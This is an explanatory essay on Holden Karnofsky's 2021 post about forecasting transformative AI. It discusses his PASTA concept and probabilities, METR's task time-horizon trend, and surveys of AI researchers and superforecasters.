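# Karnofsky on whether trends show that transformative AI is approaching

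## What Karnofsky's post asks and what it forecasts

*Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* is a blog post about forecasting the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence. Holden Karnofsky published it on his blog, Cold Takes, on 24 August 2021, as part of his series *The Most Important Century*. In the series he argues that the 21st century could matter more for humanity than any other, most likely because advanced AI would lead to explosive growth and scientific advancement. In this post he asks the narrower question of whether anyone could tell from trends visible today that such AI is on its way.

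Karnofsky wrote the 2021 post as co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he co-founded that Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* lists among the largest philanthropic funders of work to reduce AI risk. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI*). He works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its protocols for managing the risks of powerful models, and is married to the company's president. The Open Philanthropy connection matters most for reading the post, because the organization's staff produced many of the technical reports he relies on, as he discloses in neighbouring posts, and its 2016 decision to make AI risk a priority already rested partly on his view of when transformative AI might arrive.

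The post is one of four that condense hundreds of pages of those reports into a forecast of the year by which transformative AI will exist. Karnofsky opened the set on 10 August with *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, which defines the kind of AI he has in mind. *Forecasting transformative AI*, subtitled "what's the burden of proof?", followed a week later and discusses how good a forecasting method has to be before anyone should take it seriously. The post on trends is third. The fourth explains Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that compares the computation needed to train transformative AI with biological quantities such as the size of the human brain. Bio Anchors is the main source of Karnofsky's probabilities, so the third post largely prepares for the fourth by explaining why he relies on that report rather than on how capable AI looks or on what AI researchers say in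 surveys.

### Transformative AI and PASTA

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". His examples of past changes on that scale are the emergence of humans, the Agricultural Revolution and the Industrial Revolution.

The term is older than the series. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that left a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

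- It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that itself brings about such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition directly.

He called even this version "far from precise".

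Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood how large a change it describes, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He added in a footnote that developments in AI could more or less "lock in" the transition long before most of its effects appear, much as the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been settled by 1810. A forecast of transformative AI by 2036 therefore doesn't imply that most of its effects will have appeared by then.

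Karnofsky focuses on one kind of transformative AI, which he calls PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system, but Karnofsky expects many systems, built for different purposes, whose combined abilities one day cover everything in research that used to require a person. He prefers the term partly because it avoids the argument over "artificial general intelligence", usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, which is more than PASTA requires.

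Karnofsky thinks PASTA would be transformative because it would create a feedback loop. New ideas currently come from people, and the number of people grows slowly. Computers help with research but cannot do every part of it, so people remain the bottleneck. PASTA systems could do every part, including finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems. More systems would then produce more ideas, which would in turn lead to more systems. Systems that match humans at making more PASTA systems would be enough for this loop, even if no AI rewrites itself into a superior intelligence.

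Karnofsky puts the chance of something "PASTA-like enough" to count as transformative AI at:

- more than 10% by 2036
- about 50% by 2060
- about two thirds by 2100

That leaves about a third for later dates or never. The 2036 figure had barely moved in five years. In 2016 he had already given at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within two decades. Nor was the 2036 figure bold by his own standards. In the post on the burden of proof, he wrote that the steady, modest growth of the world economy made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or sooner.

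The same post includes a baseline for comparison from an Open Philanthropy report on "semi-informative priors". The report estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence using only how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. Its best guesses are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's forecast is close to this for 2036 but is about 50% for 2060, and specific evidence about AI has to justify that difference. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an exercise in looking for flaws, found his probabilities reasonable in light of the reports he cites. This is some evidence that he read the reports fairly, but the reports could still be wrong.

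### Why an election forecast is a poor model

Karnofsky gives three reasons why this forecast differs from more familiar ones. It spans decades, where a weather forecast spans days and an election forecast months. That makes it harder, and it also leaves outsiders with little to check, because he has no track record of forecasts on similar topics. (For the 2036 figure this matters less than it did in 2021, with only a decade left to run.)

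He also has little clearly relevant data. FiveThirtyEight, a website known for its American election forecasts, could draw on hundreds of polls and a model of how well polls had predicted earlier elections. Nobody has a comparable record of past forecasts of transformative AI and how they turned out. The forecaster has to rely on intuition and guesswork as much as anything to decide which data are relevant and how.

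The remaining difficulty, which shapes the rest of the post, is how to measure progress towards the outcome itself. Someone forecasting when the world's population will reach 10 billion can measure population directly and extend the trend. An election has a set date, and everyone agrees that better polling means a better chance of winning. Transformative AI has neither a set date nor an index of the "transformativeness of AI" or the "weirdness of the world" that rises a little each year towards a known mark. Karnofsky therefore doubts that people would feel transformative AI approaching well before it arrived. If he is right, the lack of such a feeling is weak evidence that it is far away.

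### From whether to when

Karnofsky regards the eventual arrival of something like PASTA as in a sense "inevitable", provided that society and computing keep advancing. So despite having little evidence, he neither ignores the possibility nor assumes that it lies in the distant future. His argument is brief. Human brains are numerous, and making one does not seem to take any particularly rare material, so it should be possible at some point to replicate the key parts of what brains do artificially. A footnote links to a fuller case by another writer, which he recommends for its intuitions about what is possible in principle, not as a reason to expect transformative AI soon.

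Karnofsky assumes that PASTA will arrive and asks what date various methods suggest. In the preceding post, he dealt with the separate question of whether the resulting date is too "wild" to believe.

The intuition about brains doesn't support a word as strong as "inevitable". Brains show that a physical system can do science, but people might still fail to find a workable design, stop looking for one, or never make it cheap enough to replace scientists. The proviso about continued advances has to rule out all of these. Some doubt about whether PASTA will ever arrive would lower the forecast only moderately. If a reader puts the chance that it never arrives at 20%, and treats Karnofsky's probabilities as assuming that it eventually does, each figure falls by a fifth, to a little over 8% by 2036, 40% by 2060 and 53% by 2100. Even this may be too large a cut, because Karnofsky allows in another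 footnote that the answer could be "Never", and the published figures may already include some doubt.

What the premise cannot do is supply a date. PASTA in 2050 and PASTA in 2500 fit the intuition about brains equally well.

### Which trends Karnofsky trusts

Karnofsky considers extending a long-running trend one of the better ways to make a forecast, but he distrusts trends in how impressive or capable AI seems. AI may not progress in the order or at the pace people expect, and researchers disagree sharply about which systems are impressive. He would rather project a measurable cause that changes predictably, such as the size and cost of AI models, and then argue that transformative AI becomes likely once that cause reaches a certain level. He compares this to predicting that water will boil because its temperature is rising, even though it is not yet bubbling. He finds the best survey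 of AI researchers consistent with his own probabilities but potentially not very informative.

Karnofsky is not entirely consistent about this. In the introduction, he lists "AI capabilities" alongside model size among the underlying facts he hopes to project. Later he gives only the size and cost of models as examples, and then calls the capability approach unreliable. The introduction may just be loosely worded, but there is also a gap in the argument. Karnofsky treats "impressive" and "capable" as the same thing, so he doesn't separately consider capabilities measured in fixed units, such as the length of task that a system can complete. Such a measure doesn't depend on taste, though it isn't a cause in the way that model size is. His worry about irregular progress applies to it fully, while his worry about clashing intuitions applies less, although experts could still disagree over how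 high the number must go before AI is transformative.

### The dispute over what would count

Karnofsky's post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good. A commenter there objected that "transformative AI" is too vague for anyone to score a forecast of it. The commenter argued that a "qualitatively different future" would not meet the standards of Philip Tetlock, a researcher known for testing forecasters' accuracy, because people could argue endlessly over whether it had arrived.

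The critic also found the comparison with the Industrial Revolution unsatisfying. The world economy grew almost threefold between about 1760 and 1840, but roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, the computer age, which also saw the fall of the Soviet Union and the rise of China. Software was one of several necessary parts of that growth, so the critic asked why it shouldn't be said to have already brought about a transition on the same scale.

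This shows how loose the wording is, but it is less convincing as a claim about the world. Stopping at 1840 leaves out most of what the Industrial Revolution led to, which is the point of Muehlhauser's footnote. Cotra's version of the definition, as given in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, requires AI that drives the world economy to grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. The critic's figures imply annual growth of about 1.4% in the earlier period and a little over 4% in the later one, so the computer age falls far short of that threshold.

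The critic also objected to the growth version, because it would be hard to tell how much of a sudden acceleration was due to software. Worse, the definition leaves out slow routes to a very strange world. An economy growing at 1% a year for another 150 years could still become one that people worried about AI would call transformed. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on the economics of transformative AI, credits its definition to Karnofsky but rules out such slow routes by specifying that the transition takes much less time than the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. It also notes that what counts is still debated.

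In reply, Karnofsky mostly conceded the point about vagueness. He agreed that the term is "quite vague" and that he could not simply hand it to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. But he thought it referred to something important, and he had seen no better way to refer to it. He liked the fuller definition in Bio Anchors, which allows for AI that is transformative without the expected effect on growth, and he thought his discussion of PASTA made the idea concrete enough. The critic made a good rejoinder, asking why a concept unfit for forecasts that anyone can score is fit for a series devoted to forecasting one number.

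They also disagreed about PASTA. The critic argued that automating science need not make growth explode. Scientists of the past might say that machines already do the vast majority of their work, and the step from 90% to 99% automation could take years at a familiar rate of growth. Karnofsky answered that some degree of automation would make science advance dramatically faster than ever before. He cited the feedback loop and the removal of the limit set by human population, but granted that the claim was neither self-evident nor "tightly proven" by the series. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, and treats automated research as a further source of acceleration. This theoretical result favours Karnofsky on where full automation leads, but does not settle how fast the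 world gets there, which was the critic's point.

The vagueness matters more for some uses of the forecast than for others. Karnofsky wanted to know whether to take transformative AI seriously now, as a funder and as a writer urging others to do so. A chance of somewhat more than 10% within 15 years answers that question under any of the definitions. But the vagueness makes it harder to check his forecast in 2036 or compare it with another forecaster's, because the checker or the other forecaster may have a different event in mind. *AI Timelines* acknowledges a version of this problem. Karnofsky compares estimates from several methods as though they described the same event, and notes that they all concern something at least as capable as PASTA, so if anything they should understate the chance of PASTA itself. He does not think the gap is a major issue, but he does not estimate its size.

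PASTA is the easier of the two terms to check. A sceptic in 2036 could look for a research activity that still needs a human. People could disagree about what counts as "essentially all", but far less than about whether the future has become qualitatively different. The probabilities are therefore most useful as forecasts of automated research. Explosive growth is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

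## Judging nearness from how capable AI looks

The most natural way to guess when PASTA will arrive is to compare AI's current abilities with those of a few years ago and extend the trend. Karnofsky starts with this method because it would work very well if AI advanced in a convenient order. An AI would first pass a fourth-grade science exam. Later systems would pass the fifth-grade exam, then the sixth, and eventually one would earn a PhD, publish a paper and do science worthy of a Nobel Prize. If these steps came regularly over several decades, anyone could predict the date of an AI scientist long in advance. Karnofsky calls this kind of progress "polite". He thinks some people casually assume another polite version, in which AI replaces truck drivers and assembly-line workers first, then teachers and IT support staff, then doctors and lawyers, and finally scientists.

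Karnofsky doesn't think anyone can reliably judge how near transformative AI is from how capable AI looks. By 1997, computers played chess at a superhuman level that hardly any adult comes close to. Yet in 2013, telling photos of cats from photos of dogs, which any small child can do, was still a worthwhile challenge for a public machine-learning contest.

AI might also advance in an order that gives little warning. It might match the hardest things insects can do, then mice, then monkeys, then humans. On that path, an AI with a ten-year-old's abilities would appear near the end, and a forecaster waiting for AI to pass school exams would see almost no progress until PASTA was close. Or AI might do anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten seconds, and so on. Karnofsky thought this order could be just as confusing for forecasters. Even with human development,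 an observer who didn't know how it turns out could watch a child from birth to age eight without realizing that the child was about a third of the way to being able to start a business or make an important discovery.

Experts also disagree about what they are seeing. Karnofsky describes one AI researcher treating a new result as a sign that powerful AI is close while another dismisses it as minor. In a passage he quotes from Bio Anchors, researchers who expected transformative AI soon pointed out that systems could already see about as well as people, understand text and win almost any strategy game. Those who expected it late pointed out that machines need far more data than people, transfer what they learn badly and do little causal reasoning. Both sets of claims could be true, so the disagreement was over which facts matter. Bio Anchors also includes a hypothetical chart in which "AI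 impressiveness" rises past a line marked transformative AI. Karnofsky sees no way to define the chart's vertical axis that experts wouldn't fiercely debate.

He uses this argument mainly against complacency, but it applies equally to excitement. An observation favours "near" over "far" only if it is more likely when PASTA is near. On the animal-brain path, people would see AI fail at schoolwork both thirty years and three years before PASTA, so the failure is weak evidence that PASTA is far away. A machine beating the world chess champion is likewise weak evidence that PASTA is near, because this happened in 1997 and PASTA has not arrived nearly three decades later.

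Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a related argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal before artificial general intelligence. He noted that Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then flew two years later. Yudkowsky was more concerned with what makes people willing to act, and Karnofsky with what the evidence supports, but both conclude that waiting until AI feels close is a mistake.

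### An axis measured in hours

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, now charts something like Karnofsky's one-second, ten-second progression. It estimates a "time horizon" for leading models, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take, not how long the model takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model then makes several attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve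 as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the length of the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. At even odds the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that every two-hour task is a coin flip. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the remainder.

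When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The following January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate of the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but its estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

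On 14 January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, a little above what the long-run trend implied, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she points to the raw results. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours.

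If 12 hours was about right for February, doubling every seven months gives roughly 32 hours by December, and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 80. Her January median looks too low at either rate. The suite that produced the 12-hour estimate can't reliably test this, because METR warned in May that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The choice of doubling time matters a great deal over longer periods. Going from a five-hour horizon to a working month (about 167 hours) takes about five doublings, which is about 35 months at the old rate and 18 at the new one. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025, a month-long horizon would arrive in autumn 2028 at the old rate or spring 2027 at the new one. An error in the starting point matters less. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under 3 hours to about 12, and across that range the new rate gives between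 14 and 21 months.

### How far to trust the line

This calculation depends most on the longest tasks, which have the least data. In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, so a month-long horizon is more than five times as long as any task in that suite. The November update added much longer tasks, but human times are also hardest to measure for long tasks.

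Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, also question an assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems, fitting the relationship between length and difficulty with a curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than one lasting a few minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on tasks held out of the fitting better than the straight line did. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. But they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern, and another flat or steep stretch between 30 and 167 hours would bring the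 month-long horizon well before or well after the dates above.

Lewis (2026) makes a more sweeping criticism in *General capability*, arguing that AI has no good vertical axis. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, just as scoring 6 out of 10 against a friend's 4 doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics. If hours of time horizon were units of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the exponential comes more from how human working time grows with difficulty than from AI. This is a good reason not to treat the chart as proof that "AI capability" is growing exponentially. It is a weaker objection to a forecast of when models will complete month-long software tasks, because that forecast is about how many hours a task takes from start to finish.

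*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also partly supports the trend. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler says cannot be tested with the public data. The choice of tasks matters too, since METR's January revision cut the post-2023 doubling time by about a fifth.

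Karnofsky was right that experts would disagree about how to measure AI capability, but he was too pessimistic about tracking progress from one-second tasks to ten-second tasks, which has turned out to be one of the easier trends to plot. These critics mostly accept that the line has risen fast and dispute what a given level on it means.

### Would a month-long horizon be PASTA?

METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs, and its reasons apply to longer horizons too. The people whose times were used to measure task length started each task without context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project would often be much quicker. The tasks are nearly all about software and are unusually well defined, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole. A 50% horizon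 also means that the model can fail half the time on tasks of that length.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) shows how much such details matter. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the expected horizon is more like hours or days.

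Company data point the same way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work simply lagged the benchmark, it would reach the same horizons 18 months later at the new rate, but Naam finds the gap widening.

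Cotra suggests that a month-long horizon could be more useful than it sounds, because longer projects are easier to split up. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the last. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably handle 80-hour tasks could tackle projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the work. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Her best candidate for a single task that takes a year is a mathematician's struggle with a hard conjecture.

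### Famous proofs before office work

Even that example has become less secure. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). These results belong near the top of Karnofsky's school ladder.

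That same month, the research group Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

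AI settled a Millennium Prize problem before it could do a research group's routine work to the group's satisfaction. This is a much more impressive example of the pattern that chess and cat pictures illustrated in 2021, and this time part of the explanation is known. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for proofs and code but not for the choice of a research direction. A forecaster can therefore say something about which parts of science AI will take over first, even without knowing when it will take over the last.

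Epoch AI's result is weaker evidence that transformative AI is far off than it may seem. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% of the marks. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the number of tasks done to an employee's standard was still zero. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The index also doesn't show which model leads in a particular field. An earlier Astra model came first overall and in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

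### AI that speeds up AI research

PASTA means automating research, so whether AI already speeds up research is a more direct sign than any test score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using the company's internal data. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from going further.

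Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would imply for Anthropic's researchers. Better algorithms are one source of progress and more computing power for training is another, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour. She then allows for new ideas getting harder to find and estimates that labour would have to increase about tenfold. The assumptions are rough, but Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

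Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published measure is an internal version of Epoch AI's index. Lewis's objection is strong here, because "twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

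If the finding is right, AI is already helping to produce better AI, which is part of Karnofsky's feedback loop. That brings PASTA closer in a way that a famous proof alone does not. But a tenfold gain for researchers is possible even if people still choose every research direction, and models were weakest at that kind of judgment in METR's November tests.

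## Reading surveys of experts

Experts disagree sharply about how impressive AI is, so a forecaster could ask many of them when transformative AI will arrive and average the answers. Averaging can be surprisingly accurate. Karnofsky cites a country fair in 1906 where 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so most of the error cancelled out.

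Averaging forecasts cancels out errors only if they are independent. Suppose each expert's forecast is the true date plus a personal error and an error that all the experts share. Averaging 352 forecasts shrinks the typical personal error by a factor of √352, or about 19, but leaves the shared error unchanged. Karnofsky hopes that many of the experts extend their own impressions of AI's progress, or do something else that yields a reasonable estimate. But he has just argued that such impressions are unreliable. If AI advances in an order that gives little warning, most of the experts will err in the same direction, and so will their average.

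### Three dates from one survey

Karnofsky considers *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), the best survey of its kind. In mid-2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 responded. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Karnofsky reads the result as about a 20% chance of HLMI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, which is close to his own forecast.

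Other questions in the survey produced much later dates. The median was about 2061 for HLMI, about 2104 for automating the work of AI researchers, and about 2138 for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

These dates can't all be right. If machines do every task better and more cheaply in 2061, they also do every task involved in AI research, so automating that job can't take another 43 years. For any given year, the chance that machines can do AI research must be at least as high as the chance that they can do all occupations, which must be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. HLMI should therefore have the latest date of the three, or tie for it, but it has the earliest.

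Different people answered the HLMI and full-automation questions, so this result doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Karnofsky concludes that the researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard". Other details support him. The survey took about 12 minutes, and a third of those asked said they had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would arrive.

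Karnofsky's footnote on this originally expanded HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum couldn't see why human-level AI should be able to take over every job, and so couldn't see the inconsistency. The reader then checked the survey and found that the H stands for "high". Karnofsky corrected the version on his blog, but the wrong term remains in a footnote to his later post on expert opinion. The difference matters because respondents to an earlier survey were asked about machines that could do *most* professions as well as a typical person. Under that definition, they could consistently expect a long wait before machines could do the remaining professions.

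HLMI also goes beyond what PASTA requires, so if the respondents were consistent, they would expect PASTA before 2061. But they gave 2104 as the date for automating AI research, the job in the survey closest to PASTA.

### Did later surveys close the gap?

Grace and various colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results. The numbers in brackets show how many people answered each question.

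| Survey | Respondents | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 |

AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

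The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Good forecasters should respond to important news, but such a sudden jump is also consistent with respondents extrapolating from their impressions of the latest systems. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a more direct sign of this. They asked how far each respondent's own area had come towards human-level performance since the respondent started working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach that level 19 years after the 2023 survey. That is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation.

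Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the full-automation dates may allow for a catastrophe. This can't explain the whole gap. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests roughly 30% by 2037. They gave full automation only a 10% chance by 2037. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to think that a disruption big enough to block automation was about two-thirds likely within 14 years.

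Some respondents may have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the question told them to consider only whether machines *could* do the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science, which are the jobs PASTA would have to do. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. If so, Karnofsky's diagnosis counts against the figure he relies on, because the people who gave later dates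 had thought about automation in more detail.

Even the HLMI median combines answers to two different questions. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the others gave its chance of arriving within a fixed number of years. In 2023 the first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to the answers and averaging them involves further judgment calls. The shift towards earlier dates is better supported than any particular date, since even 34 years is less than the 37 that the 2022 survey gave for both formats combined.

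Karnofsky called the 2016 survey consistent with his forecast, though "potentially not very informative". The caveat is better supported than the claim of consistency. His forecast matches the answers about tasks, but a sceptic who expected transformative AI in the 2100s could claim the same support from the answers about occupations. Even the HLMI answers now put the 50% mark 13 years before his. The surveys do support the more modest claim in his later post, that he isn't contradicting any expert consensus.

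### Building AI and forecasting it

In that post Karnofsky also questions whether AI researchers are the right people to ask. He argues that relying on them alone would be like relying on solar-energy developers or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is different from forecasting its progress. Forecasting transformative AI also draws on neuroscience, economics, history and the philosophy of probability. No job or credential covers all of this, and no established academic field studies the question.

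A sceptic might therefore wait until hundreds of specialists have criticized each other's work and reached a consensus. Karnofsky replies that transformative AI could arrive before such a field matures, and that no new idea could gain acceptance if everyone ignored ideas without a consensus. This is a good reason to examine his forecast now, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right.

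The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, which give some idea of how well AI researchers forecast AI. In 2023 the median forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years after the survey, as Live Science reported in September 2026. The researchers have also expected some milestones too early. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee within about six years, and in 2023 they still thought this was some years off. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks compared across the surveys had moved later since 2016, even though the forecast for HLMI had moved earlier.

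### Do skilled forecasters do better?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, took the superforecasters' predictions about the price of computing, spending on the largest AI training run and the efficiency of algorithms. She and the institute put these into Cotra's model, which estimates when someone could afford the computation to train transformative AI. The model gave about a 35% chance by 2070 and a median date of around 2090, compared with 2050 for Cotra's own inputs. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%.

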